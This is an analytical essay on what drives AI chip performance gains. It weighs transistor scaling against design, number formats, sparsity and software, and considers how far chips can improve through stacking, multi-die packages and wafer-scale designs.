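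Delivered performance can also grow faster than peak performance. Software alone made NVIDIA's A100 up to 2.5 times as fast on MLPerf, a standard set of AI tests, in about two and a half years. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Peak performance is therefore a poor guide to usefulness over a year or two, but most attempts to divide the gains still rely on it.

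### Taking Huang's law apart

The best-known claim about GPU progress is "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive. Merritt writes in *Heeding Huang's Law*, an NVIDIA blog post, that *IEEE Spectrum* coined the name and a *Wall Street Journal* column popularized it. In the version Huang presented in 2024, performance rose from 19 trillion operations per second on the 2016 P100 to 20,000 trillion on the 2024 B200, a 1,053-fold gain in eight years. That is 138% a year, about twice the MIT group's rate.

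The two speeds describe different kinds of work. The P100's figure is for 16-bit numbers, and the B200's is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. Removing sparsity halves the B200's figure to 10,000 trillion, and converting to 16-bit numbers then divides it by four.

| Step | B200, trillion operations per second | Gain over the P100 |
|---|---|---|
| As advertised (4-bit, with sparsity) | 20,000 | 1,053-fold |
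| Without sparsity | 10,000 | 526-fold |
| Converted to 16-bit numbers | 2,500 | 132-fold |
| Divided by the growth in transistors | | 9.7-fold |

The last row uses both transistor counts. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Puts The Accelerator To The Metal With Pascal* gives 15.3 billion for the P100's chip, and NVIDIA gives 208 billion for the B200's two dies. The count therefore rose 13.6-fold, and the amount of 16-bit arithmetic per second per transistor rose 9.7-fold.

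Huang's choice of versions makes the gain look slightly larger. NVIDIA (2016) rated the fastest P100 at more than 21 trillion operations per second, and the 1,000-watt B200 reaches 2,250 trillion with 16-bit numbers. With these figures, the gain is 107-fold, or about 8-fold per transistor.

On a logarithmic scale, growth in transistor count accounts for 38% of Huang's thousandfold gain. The gain per transistor accounts for 33%, the shorter format for 20%, and sparsity for the rest. Without the shorter format and sparsity, the transistor count's share rises to 53%.

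These shares depend heavily on the starting year. NVIDIA's next top-end datacentre GPU after the P100 was the V100 of 2017, the first with tensor cores. In his talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, NVIDIA's chief scientist Bill Dally (2023) put its speed at 125 trillion operations per second, 6.6 times Huang's figure for the P100. NVIDIA (2024) lists 21 billion transistors on 815 mm² for the V100, only 1.4 times as many as in the P100. Half of the eight-year gain per transistor in Huang's law had therefore arrived by the end of the first year, or more than two-thirds on a logarithmic scale.

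From the V100 to the B200, 16-bit performance rose 20-fold and the transistor count 9.9-fold, so performance per transistor only doubled in seven years. The higher transistor count accounts for 77% of the performance gain. About 54% comes from higher density, since the B200 fits roughly five times as many transistors into each square millimetre, and 23% comes from using twice the area of silicon. Design accounts for only part of the remaining twofold gain per transistor, since a higher clock speed and a much higher power rating probably also contributed.

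### Dally's division

NVIDIA itself gives transistors far less credit. In the same talk, Dally divided a thousandfold gain in the speed of running AI models, from a 2012 GPU to the H100, among four causes. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to the B200, for a gain of about 5,000-fold. The percentages in this table show each of his factors as a share of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

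| Cause | Factor, 2012 to the H100 | Share | Factor, 2012 to the B200 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 40% | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% | 2 | 8% |
| Larger die area | | | 2 | 8% |
| All together | 1,000 | 100% | 4,800 | 100% |

"Complex instructions" do more arithmetic at once. A GPU uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect its inputs, by Dally's figures for a "45 nm" process. A simple instruction that does one multiplication and one addition uses only 1.5 picojoules for the arithmetic, so each operation uses nearly 16 picojoules in total. The matrix instruction that NVIDIA introduced in 2017 uses 110 picojoules to do 128 operations, plus the same 30 for overhead, or about 1.1 picojoules per operation. This is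 a 14-fold reduction, close to the 12.5 that Dally claims. Engineers could have made much of this reduction without smaller transistors. Google, for example, built the first version of its Tensor Processing Unit on a "28 nm" process, the generation NVIDIA was using in 2012.

Dally counts the move from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers as a 16-fold gain, while the Huang's law calculation would count it as fourfold. His factor is larger because he is considering energy. To multiply two numbers, a circuit has to combine every bit of one with every bit of the other, so a quarter of the bits means a sixteenth of the work. He cites figures from Mark Horowitz, a member of the Stanford group that collected the processor data, that support this for multiplication, which takes 3.1 picojoules for 32-bit integers and 0.2 for 8-bit ones. But addition still takes about a third of the energy it did with 32 bits,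 and moving the numbers around takes about a quarter. The 16-fold figure is thus an upper estimate of the energy saved by using shorter numbers.

The small factor for manufacturing has a similar origin. In a lecture in Singapore, transcribed in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally said that he used performance per watt to decide how much to credit to the manufacturing process. The names "28 nm" and "4 nm" differ by a factor of seven, but the spacing of the wires shrank by a factor of slightly less than three, so he settled on three. That is sensible for energy, because at a nearly fixed voltage the energy per switch falls roughly in line with length. But wires a third as far apart in both directions also leave room for up to nine times as many transistors in the same area, and Dally's list has no entry for those extra transistors.

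NVIDIA's large chip of the 2012 generation had 7.1 billion transistors, according to The Next Platform, and the H100 has 80 billion. Dividing the thousandfold gain by this 11-fold growth leaves an 89-fold gain per transistor. By this method, transistors account for 35% of the gain instead of 13%, even though the chips and their speeds are the same.

Dally's factors are also too tidy to take literally. His 2024 slides put the improvement in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold, so the B200 gets its 5,000-fold speedup partly by using four times as much power. A larger die doesn't reduce the energy per operation, so the other four factors should multiply to about 1,250 if they measure energy. They actually multiply to 2,400, so at least one of them is probably too large or measures something other than energy. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to emphasize design's contribution, since it designs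 chips and pays TSMC to manufacture them. These problems don't undermine his main point that a GPU built in 2012 to the H100's design principles would have been vastly better at AI than the one NVIDIA sold.

### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The accelerator wall*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about specialized chips. They used the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model the performance a chip should get from its physical properties alone. The model uses the chip's manufacturing process, die size, clock speed and power limit to estimate how many transistors can be active at once and how fast they can work. They then divided a chip's actual improvement by the improvement the model predicts. This ratio, which they call the chip specialization return, measures how much better designers had become at using a given set of transistors.

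Bitcoin-mining chips are the clearest case. They only repeat one fixed calculation, and between late 2012 and mid-2016 their speed per square millimetre rose 510-fold. In the model, better transistors account for a factor of 307 and better design for only 1.7, so transistors supplied 92% of the gain. In graphics, new GPUs drew 13 to 16 times as many frames per second as the oldest ones in the comparison, but better design contributed a factor of only 1.0 to 1.6, so transistors supplied at least 80% of the gain. Among chips that decode video, the fastest was 64 times as fast as the slowest but made slightly worse use of its transistors.

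The Bitcoin figure is unusually high because mining chips caught up on about a decade of other companies' manufacturing progress in 15 months. The first mining chips used old, cheap processes, and once mining became profitable, their makers switched to modern ones, going from "110 nm" to "28 nm". Designers had no time to improve much in between.

Neural networks gave a different result. Fuchs and Wentzlaff examined published designs for two image-recognition networks on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. All of the designs used "28 nm" or "20 nm" chips, so the transistors could improve only a little, and the return to design rose as much as sixfold within about two years. The researchers put this down to the youth of the field and expected it to level off. (The very fastest designs owed their lead to using more of the chip.)

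Their Bitcoin data also contain a much larger jump than any of these. The best mining chips were about 600,000 times as fast per unit of area as the baseline, an ordinary CPU, but only about 600 times as fast as the first mining chips. The moves from CPUs to GPUs, then to FPGAs and finally to dedicated mining chips therefore brought roughly a thousandfold gain, most of it from design. After that, nearly all progress came from transistors.

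GPUs for AI have followed a milder version of this pattern. The tensor core brought a large gain at once in 2017, and the gain per transistor in the seven years after it was only about twofold. Dally starts his comparison in 2012, before the jump, and so finds that design did most of the work. Fuchs and Wentzlaff compare dedicated chips with other dedicated chips and find that transistors did. (Their data on GPUs end in about 2017 and concern games, so they say nothing directly about tensor cores.)

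### Why no division is the correct one

Choosing the same years would not remove the disagreement, because design and transistors depend on each other. A designer can't add a thousand arithmetic units to a chip that has no room for them, and extra transistors are useless until a design uses them. SIGARCH, the computer architects' branch of the ACM, makes this point about GPUs on its blog: their parallelism grew because chips had more transistors, even though it looks like a feature of the design.

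An invented example shows the effect on the arithmetic. Suppose engineers could build both an old design and a new one with both old and new transistors, and measured these speeds:

| | Old transistors | New transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Old design | 1 | 4 |
| New design | 3 | 40 |

The total gain is 40-fold. Adding only the new transistors to the old chip makes it 4 times as fast, which is 38% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. But removing them from the finished chip cuts its speed from 40 to 3 times that of the old chip, a factor of 13.3, or 70% of the gain. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the two improvements would give only a 12-fold gain if they were independent (4 × 3), and the remaining factor of 3.3 requires both. An analyst can split that factor equally, which gives transistors 54% of the gain, but the equal split is a convention that no measurement could confirm.

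Studies tend to favour either the manufacturing process or chip design, often without saying so. Dally credits the process with reducing the energy needed for switching, and credits design with everything done with the extra transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff assume that each active transistor should add its share of speed, so a designer who fills a larger chip with more copies of the same circuit earns no credit. This is too harsh on designers, because it is difficult to make thousands of units work together efficiently. Dally's method is too generous to them, since most of those units would not have fitted on the 2012 chip.

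### A range for the transistors' share

For gains in peak performance in a fixed number format, a fair range for the share due to transistors is one-quarter to three-quarters. The low end comes from Dally's division. Excluding number formats and sparsity leaves a factor of 12.5 from complex instructions and 2.5 from manufacturing, so manufacturing's share is 27%. The high end comes from comparing the V100 and the B200, where the growing transistor count accounts for 77% of the gain. The Bitcoin figure of 92% lies outside the range because AI chips had no comparable backlog of manufacturing progress to catch up on. For a gain that includes shorter formats, as Huang's law does, a fair range is lower, from Dally's 13% to the 38% found by counting transistors.

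The high end describes recent years better, since the tensor core was a single event. The low end fits the whole period since 2012 and allows for another such event.

Forecasts depend heavily on where in this range the transistors' share falls. The MIT group's doubling time of 1.43 years for 16-bit performance means 0.70 doublings a year. If transistors supplied a quarter of that and then stopped improving, the other causes would still double performance every 1.9 years. If transistors supplied three-quarters, the doubling time would lengthen to 5.7 years. Growth would slow less if transistors only stopped shrinking, because part of that three-quarters came from using more silicon. With only the 54% due to density removed, performance would double every 3.1 years.

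All three doubling times assume that the other causes would keep their old pace without new transistors to work with. Some probably wouldn't, for the same reason that the shares overlap, so the true doubling times would be longer.

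## Estimating what better design can add with a fixed number of transistors

We can estimate how long the other causes of progress could last by assuming that transistors stop improving altogether. A designer then has the same 208 billion transistors as NVIDIA's B200, at the same density, and each one uses as much energy to switch as it does today. The chip can still get faster at AI work if it uses numbers with fewer bits, uses less energy on anything other than arithmetic, skips multiplications by zero, or leaves fewer circuits idle.

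All four methods remove waste, so the gain from each is limited. If overhead takes 20% of a chip's energy, removing all of it lets the chip do only 1.25 times as much work for the same power (1/0.8). When transistors were shrinking, by contrast, each generation could repeat the gain of the one before.

### Shorter numbers

The wires and memory in a chip carry a fixed number of bits per cycle, so halving the length of each number lets them deliver twice as many. The chip can also multiply twice as many numbers without more circuitry, because a multiplier for numbers half as long needs only about a quarter as much. This doesn't require more power, since two short multiplications use less energy than one long one. Hennessy's *The End of Moore’s Law & Faster General Purpose Computing* (2019) lists 3.7 picojoules for a 32-bit multiplication and 1.1 for a 16-bit one.

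The B200, which is already on sale, has circuits for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Switching to 4-bit numbers could make a program that uses 16-bit numbers run up to four times as fast, and one that uses 8-bit numbers up to twice as fast. How much of this speedup a developer can get depends on how much accuracy the AI model loses to rounding.

Four bits can encode only 16 values. In the usual layout, one bit gives the sign and the other three encode a magnitude of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. That is too coarse for most models, so each small group of values also shares a scale factor. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026) reproduces an AI-written summary of one design for such formats. On GPUs without circuits for the scaling, a shared-scale format took 2.14 times as many instructions as plain 8-bit integers. The design's inventors claim that adding these circuits would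 increase the chip's area by only 1.4%.

Training a model in 4-bit numbers is harder than running a finished one in them. Training adjusts a model's weights (the numbers it learns) through many tiny corrections, and adding 0.1 to a weight of 4 has no effect if the next value up is 6. Training programs therefore usually keep a copy of the weights in a longer format and use short numbers for only part of the work. If a program spends 80% of its time on work that can move from 8 bits to 4, and that work then runs twice as fast, the whole program runs 1.67 times as fast.

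After 4 bits, only two halvings remain, to 2 bits and then 1, and scale factors reduce the gain from each. If 16 values share an 8-bit scale, each 4-bit value takes 4.5 bits and each 2-bit value takes 2.5, so moving from 4 bits to 2 would reduce the data by a factor of 1.8. A model might also need more weights to make up for their lower precision, and if it needed 1.8 times as many, the gain would disappear. Going from 32 bits to 4 gave three doublings, or a factor of 8, while going below 4 could give at most a factor of 3, and probably much less.

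### Removing overhead

A general-purpose processor uses most of its energy on work other than arithmetic. By Hennessy's figures, the multiplication itself uses only 8% of the energy of a 32-bit multiply instruction. Control circuits use 60%, fetching the instruction uses 20%, and reading the numbers from registers, the small stores next to the arithmetic circuits, uses 12%. If a designer removed everything except the multiplication, the same energy could perform 12.5 times as many multiplications.

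Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, came close to this limit. It has a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers, each with an adder. Each multiplier holds one weight, while inputs move across the grid and running sums move down it. This lets the chip use a number up to 256 times without reading it from the registers again. Hennessy reports that this reuse saves more energy than the whole grid uses. Control circuits take up 2% of the chip, compared with 30% of an Intel Skylake core.

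*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), by Yazdanbakhsh of Google DeepMind, reports a 30- to 80-fold gain in operations per watt for the first TPU. Part of that gain came from the TPU's use of 8-bit integers, which are shorter than the floating-point numbers used by the GPUs in Hennessy's comparison.

Designers cannot repeat this saving on a chip that already has it. By Dally's figures, overhead took about 95% of the energy of a simple GPU instruction, but only 21% for NVIDIA's matrix instruction (30 of 140 picojoules). Removing that remaining overhead would increase the arithmetic done per joule by a factor of 1.27. If a later instruction did four times as much arithmetic with the same overhead, removing the overhead would gain only a factor of 1.07.

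The first chip designed for a particular kind of work can still make it much faster, though AI has already had most of that gain. Anton, a machine built in 2008 for scientific simulations, was 500 times as fast as ordinary hardware of the time, according to Yazdanbakhsh. In *If transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, an article from MIT's computer science laboratory, Tao Schardl says that specialized hardware can run applications tens to hundreds of times faster.

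### Skipping zeros

Programs usually gain less from sparsity than the doubling in speed that NVIDIA advertises. Developers first have to set two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, which can make a model less accurate. Only the layers where they have done this can run twice as fast. If those layers originally took up two-thirds of the running time, the whole program runs 1.5 times as fast. Many models have zeros in irregular places, and finding them takes extra work. Hennessy listed sparse data as an open problem in 2019.

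Sparsity also saves less memory as numbers get shorter, because the chip has to store the position of each remaining weight. The simplest method uses 2 bits per position. With 16-bit weights, a group of four shrinks from 64 bits to 36, a factor of 1.8. With 4-bit weights, it shrinks from 16 bits to 12, a factor of only 1.3. Multiplying the full gain from 4-bit numbers by the full gain from sparsity will therefore overestimate the speed of any program limited by memory.

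### Fitting software to the chip

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) made the best-known case for progress without smaller transistors in *There's plenty of room at the Top*. They started with a short Python program that multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an 18-core Intel machine, then improved it in stages without changing the hardware. Schardl (2023), a co-author of that paper, presented a version with the stages in a different order to an MIT class in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*.

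| Change to the program | Speed-up, Leiserson and colleagues | Speed-up, Schardl |
|---|---|---|
| Java instead of Python | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| C instead of Java | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Better order of loops | | 6.5 |
| Compiler's optimization settings | | 3.3 |
| All 18 cores instead of one | about 7 | 18 |
| Blocks small enough for the cache | about 20 | 2.3 |
| Vector instructions | about 9 | 3.3 |
| All together | 62,806 | 53,292 |

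Python is slow here because the computer interprets each step as the program runs, while a compiler translates C into machine instructions beforehand. Splitting the matrices into small blocks keeps the numbers in fast memory until the program has finished with them. Vector instructions perform one operation on several numbers at once.

In the original, the 18 cores made the program only about 7 times faster because it was still waiting for memory. Schardl had already improved the order of the loops before adding the cores, so he got the full 18-fold speed-up. The credit for each step therefore depends on the order in which the steps are taken, as it does with transistors and chip design.

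These speed-ups are large mainly because the original Python program used less than a thousandth of one percent of the machine's peak performance. Schardl's final version reached 42% of the peak, so perfect software could run at most 2.4 times as fast. Intel's library was about 1.3 times as fast as Schardl's version over repeated runs.

Much ordinary software is closer to the Python program than to the final one. MIT CSAIL gives the example of a program built from 20 layers of reused code. If each layer is 80% as efficient as a custom solution, the whole program is about 1% as efficient as it could be (0.8^20). Companies could speed up programs like this for years without buying a better chip.

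AI programs have much less room for speedups. Developers often write them in Python, but the Python code mostly calls a tuned library to multiply matrices. Large computing bills also give companies a strong reason to tune their code. By Yazdanbakhsh's figures, training the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 took about 1.72 million GPU-hours, so cutting that by 1% would have saved about 17,200. Programmers have also rewritten the slowest steps of language models to fetch less data from memory, as in the widely used FlashAttention.

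GPUs still waste some time. Sankaralingam describes a performance model he co-wrote that adds about 4 microseconds each time a GPU starts a new routine and 10 microseconds each time several GPUs combine their results. If a language model has 80 layers and the GPUs combine results twice per layer, they lose 1.6 milliseconds on every token (a word or part of a word). If a token takes 10 milliseconds in all, eliminating this delay would make the language model 1.19 times as fast.

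Fu's prediction that better software would bring the next tenfold gain can come true only for programs that run at 10% of peak speed or less. Some AI programs do, especially when they generate text for a few users at a time. But memory speed usually limits these programs, and software can't make the memory itself faster.

Tuning can bring new gains when the hardware changes. Schardl moved the program with cache-sized blocks to a newer machine with 5.5 times the peak performance, and it ran only 1.2 times as fast. Rewriting it by hand for the new machine's wider vector instructions made it 21 times as fast and brought it to 58% of peak. One promising version halved the number of reads from the cache but ran slower, because the same part of the processor had to both rearrange the numbers and do some of the arithmetic. Programmers have to learn such details again for each new chip, but if chips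 stopped changing, they would eventually have no new details to find.

### Whether automated search can find better designs

Sankaralingam, of NVIDIA Research, argues that chip designers have overlooked large gains and that AI can find them. A simplified processor with 20 yes-or-no choices and 30 settings of ten values each has about 10^36 possible designs (the paper says 10^39, an arithmetic error). Companies test the settings thoroughly by simulation, but by his estimate a team considers only 50 to 100 different structures per generation. A good design was enough while transistors improved quickly, but he thinks companies now need to find the best one.

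His main example is how language models answer a prompt. A model first reads the whole prompt at once ("prefill"), which keeps the arithmetic units busy. It then writes the answer one token at a time ("decode"), which leaves many of those units waiting for data from memory. Using different hardware for the two phases could raise throughput by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5. Yet every major chip company kept selling one design for both, and the paper *Splitwise* formally described the split only in 2024.

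The example shows that people can miss a valuable idea for years, but it is weaker evidence that automated search would find such ideas sooner. People found this one, and nobody tested whether an AI system would have found it earlier. Sankaralingam also says that companies faced economic pressure to sell a single product, which a better search would not have changed.

He supports the argument with an experiment on 95 recent papers about chip design. One AI model read the first three pages of each paper and described the problem without the solution. Another proposed five solutions to each problem, and a third compared each proposal with the full paper. The third model rated 471 of the 475 proposals viable, and 232 of them matched the published solution.

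The result is impressive as a test of ideas, especially since the model he used, Claude Opus 4.5, is no longer among the strongest. But an AI model did the judging, and the experiment didn't measure how much faster the proposed chips would be. The problems also came from researchers who had already found them worth solving, so the experiment mostly didn't test the ability to choose the right problem, which Sankaralingam says is now the scarce skill.

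The measured benefits he reports are savings in designers' time. An AI agent wrote simulators for eight new cache designs in hours instead of months, and he cites other work in which agents took a design from a specification to a layout ready for manufacture. He expects the search for a new design to take weeks instead of many months, and purely human research in the field to be obsolete by 2028. Even if he is right about the timing, a faster search would mainly achieve the remaining gains sooner, because those gains are limited by how much overhead is left to remove.

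### How changing workloads limit specialization

A specialized design is worth building only if the work it was built for lasts. In *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, Lu (2026) calculates how large its advantage must be. In Lu's model, a share S of the work keeps giving better results with more computing power, but must run on programmable circuits because its methods keep changing. The rest can run on either programmable or specialized circuits, and the specialized ones are R times as efficient at it.

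If a designer gives a share x of the chip to specialized circuits, the running time is

T = (1 − S) / (1 + (R − 1)x) + S / (1 − x).

The first term falls as x rises, because the fixed part of the work gets faster hardware. The second term rises, because the changing part has less of the chip to run on. Starting from x = 0, adding specialized circuits reduces the total time only if R is greater than 1/(1 − S). The circuits must be more than 10 times as efficient when S is 90%, and more than 20 times when S is 95%.

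The formula also gives the best result for circuits that are 10 times as efficient:

| Share of work that must stay programmable | Best share of the chip to specialize | Speed-up of the whole chip |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 2.00 |
| 50% | 17% | 1.25 |
| 80% | 5% | 1.02 |
| 90% | 0% | 1.00 |

A tenfold advantage can therefore be almost useless, as in the third row. However, the model is built on the assumption that specialized circuits can't help with the changing work. The TPU did help, by speeding up matrix multiplication, which very different AI models all use. Lu avoids a contradiction by counting such circuits as programmable, so the argument is only against narrow designs, such as a chip built around the details of one AI model.

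Yazdanbakhsh and Sankaralingam disagree about how quickly AI work changes. Yazdanbakhsh says models change every few months or even weeks, so a chip designed for the language models of 2020 might be outdated by 2025. In response to this kind of worry, Sankaralingam says most large models now share one basic design, the transformer, and take many months to train, which gives chip designers time to see what the models require.

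The worse a chip handles work it wasn't designed for, the more stable its workload needs to be. Suppose a narrow chip is three times as fast as a general one on the work it fits and half as fast on everything else. It is faster overall only if the work it fits would take up more than 60% of the general chip's time. The owner needs that share to stay above 60% for years, since the chip still has to be tested and manufactured after the design is finished.

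Separate hardware for prefill and decode looks fairly safe by this standard, because the split exists in any model that processes a prompt at once and generates its answer token by token. A chip built around one particular way of handling long prompts would be much riskier.

### What is left

The table estimates how much faster a chip like the B200 could run AI work without better transistors, compared with well-tuned code that uses 8-bit numbers. The estimates are rough judgements based on the calculations above. The low figures allow for models that tolerate little rounding and for companies that have already taken part of the gain.

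| Source | Low | High | Once or recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers | 1.3 | 2 | Once |
| Going below 4 bits | 1 | 1.8 | Once |
| Skipping zeros | 1 | 1.5 | Once |
| Removing the remaining instruction overhead | 1 | 1.3 | Once |
| Fitting software to the chip | 1.2 | 2.5 | Could recur when chips or models change |
| Separate hardware for prefill and decode | 1 | 2.5 | Once, though a new kind of work could offer a similar gain |
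| Automated search | | | No separate factor; brings the other gains sooner |

Multiplying the gains in each column gives a range from 1.6-fold to 44-fold, but the upper figure is too high because some of the gains overlap. Better software and separate hardware both make use of idle arithmetic units. If the units are busy 40% of the time, the two together can give at most a factor of 2.5. Skipping zeros and going below 4 bits both discard information from the same weights, and few models are likely to remain accurate enough to use with both. Counting only the larger gain from each pair lowers the upper figure to about 12-fold.

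A gain of 1.6-fold to 12-fold equals roughly one to five years of progress at the MIT group's rate for 16-bit peak performance, which doubled every 1.43 years. Spread over a decade, the gain is between 5% and 28% a year. In the most hopeful estimate from past gains, causes other than transistors doubled performance every 1.9 years on their own. At that pace, they would use up even the 12-fold gain in less than seven years.

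The gains won't arrive at a steady rate. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* calls them "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic". The paper's summary, reproduced in Shalf's *Codesign for Energy Efficient Computing* (2025), adds that they are easier to get when one company controls a large part of the system and can pool the costs and benefits. In October 2026, Koomey still cited the paper as a guide to the remaining opportunities and said capturing them would take changes in organization and business models as well as technology. AI companies that design their own chips and software are well placed to capture them.

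An invention as important as the tensor core could raise the upper estimate, but it would have to remove some other large source of waste. The largest on Hennessy's list is memory access. A single access to memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, more than a thousand times the energy of a 16-bit multiplication. The memory in AI chips is more efficient, but fetching a number still takes far more energy than multiplying it. A designer can reduce the energy per multiplication by using each fetched number many times, as the TPU does. That works well for prefill, but much less well for decode with few users, where the chip fetches most of the model's weights again for every token.

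## Adding transistors without making them smaller

The estimate for better design assumes a fixed number of transistors, but manufacturers can keep adding transistors even if they can't shrink them. They can put more dies in a package, stack dies, use a whole wafer as one chip, or build several layers of transistors on one die. All of these methods use more silicon or more manufacturing steps, so the extra transistors cost money. They also need power.

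### More dies side by side

The dies in a multi-die package sit side by side on a base with very fine wiring, which carries data between them much faster than a circuit board could. Like the B200, NVIDIA's Rubin has two dies at about the reticle limit, but it has 1.6 times as many transistors, so most of the increase must come from higher density. Once density stops rising, designers can add more dies instead.

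Manufacturers measure large packages in multiples of the reticle limit. TSMC (2026) already produces packages of 5.5 reticles and plans one of 14 reticles for 2028, with room for about ten large processor dies and 20 stacks of memory. Ten dies like Rubin's would have 1.68 trillion transistors, which would pass Gelsinger's target of a trillion by 2030 without shrinking transistors further.

Large packages are hard to make, partly because they bend. SemiAnalysis saw severe warping in an Intel test package 240 mm square, which is the area of about 67 reticles. Even four large dies may be too many. NVIDIA had planned a four-die chip for 2027. It went back to two dies because of manufacturing concerns, according to an unconfirmed report in Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*.

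### Dies and memory in stacks

Stacking puts more silicon in the same area. According to Tom's Hardware, AMD's MI455X, a 2026 rival to Rubin, has two base dies that hold cache and connections, with four compute dies on top of each. AMD joins them by hybrid bonding, in which the copper contacts of two very flat dies fuse directly, without solder, so the contacts can be smaller and closer together. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) reports that the whole device has 320 billion transistors, 72% more than its predecessor. Part of that increase comes from a newer "2 nm" process. TSMC plans to offer stacks of two dies made on its still newer A14 process in 2029.

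Memory makers have taken stacking furthest. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of thin memory dies stacked and joined by vertical wires, beside the processor in the same package. NVIDIA's Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM in stacks of 12 dies. HBM uses one transistor per bit, so 288 gigabytes needs roughly 2.5 trillion transistors, matching Wccftech's figure. The memory has more than seven times as many transistors as the processor dies, although it does no arithmetic. A forecast of transistors per package can be wrong by a factor of eight if it doesn't specify whether it includes memory.

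### Whole wafers

The American company Cerebras makes one chip from each wafer instead of cutting it into many dies. Its WSE-3 is a square of silicon with 4 trillion transistors and an area of 46,225 mm², about 54 reticles. Data can cross the chip without leaving the silicon.

A chip of this size always has defects. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) assumes one defect per 1,000 mm² on TSMC's "5 nm" process, or about 46 on each WSE-3. If a single defect ruined the chip, only about one in 10^20 would work. Cerebras instead divides the chip into 970,000 tiny cores, turns off the faulty ones, and sends data around them.

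Each core on Cerebras's WSE-3 takes up about 0.05 mm², against roughly 6 mm² for a processor block on NVIDIA's H100, so a defect disables far less silicon. Cerebras calculates that a wafer of H100-sized dies loses 164 times as much area to defects as the WSE-3 does. But the WSE-3 is sold with 93% of its cores turned on and the H100 with 92% of its blocks, because both companies hold back many more spares than this simple count of defects requires. The comparison shows that wafer-scale chips are practical, but not that they waste much less silicon.

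The WSE-3's main weakness is memory capacity. It has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, less than a sixth of Rubin's HBM, although the newest version can read its SRAM about 2,000 times as fast as Rubin can read its HBM. According to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Cerebras plans to stack ordinary memory on a later wafer, which would free some of the silicon now used for SRAM.

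### Layers of transistors on one die

Two laboratories reported progress in 2026 on stacking the transistors themselves. IBM (2026) announced a "nanostack" design with nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, almost twice the density of the "2 nm" chip it showed in 2021. Like imec's CFET, the nanostack puts n and p transistors on different levels. IBM bonds two wafers with a thin insulating layer between them and staggers the transistors like bricks.

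Stacking accounts for only part of that gain. IBM Research's *What is a nanostack?* explains that the design also relies on wires less than 18 nm apart, centre to centre. If the wires in the 2021 chip were 22 nm apart, as in imec's "2 nm" generation, narrower spacing alone could make the new design about 1.2 times as dense. By that rough estimate, the narrower spacing contributes just under a third of the doubling, on a logarithmic scale.

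IBM has built working inverters, but its figures for speed and energy are projections, and it describes them inconsistently. In the announcement, IBM projects up to 50% more performance or 70% greater energy efficiency. In the explainer, it projects 70% less energy use, which is a much larger improvement because 70% greater efficiency reduces the energy for a task by only 41%. IBM Research's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* estimates that an AI chip made this way could be six times as fast as today's popular ones. Twice the transistors at 1.5 times the speed would make it three times as fast, so the remaining factor of two must come from other changes or from comparing it with chips made on older processes.

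The University of Illinois group led by Qing Cao built layers of transistors one above another on a single wafer. Making good silicon transistors normally takes temperatures near 1,000°C, but anything above about 400°C can damage the wiring of a finished layer below. *A new way to build chips* (O'Boyle, 2026) explains that the group prepared silicon sheets no more than 10 nm thick on another wafer, added the necessary impurities there, and then rolled the sheets onto the finished circuits at no more than 200°C. Connections between such layers can be 10 to 100 times as dense as those between bonded dies.

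The group made three layers of 625 transistors each. The transistors carried about as much current as ordinary silicon transistors, and at least three to four times as much as stacked transistors made from other materials. The researchers also built a six-transistor SRAM cell spread over all three layers, which could help with SRAM, the part of a chip that has shrunk least.

Between 98% and 100% of the transistors worked, which is impressive for a university laboratory but far from good enough for a processor. If 99% of transistors work, the chance that all 625 in a layer work is about 0.2%. For 60% of billion-transistor layers to have no faults, no more than about one transistor in two billion can fail.

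### Heat and power delivery

The usual objection to stacking is heat. The B200 is rated at 1,000 watts and its two dies have a total area of about 16 cm², which works out to 62.5 watts per square centimetre. This figure is slightly too high, since the memory uses some of the power. If a manufacturer added a second, equally active layer to each die, and the energy per switch didn't change, the cooling system would have to remove 125 watts from each square centimetre. Doubling the number of dies side by side would also double the total power, but the power per square centimetre would stay the same because the cooled area would double too.

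Existing products suggest that two layers can be cooled. The WSE-3 uses about 27 kilowatts, or 58 watts per cm². In 2026 Cerebras announced a Turbo version that runs the same "5 nm" silicon at twice the clock speed. According to SemiAnalysis, better power delivery and cooling made this possible. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) infers that the Turbo uses about 54 kilowatts. That would be 117 watts per cm², close to the figure for two B200 layers. Cerebras hasn't published the Turbo's power consumption, which could be higher if the faster clock needs a higher voltage.

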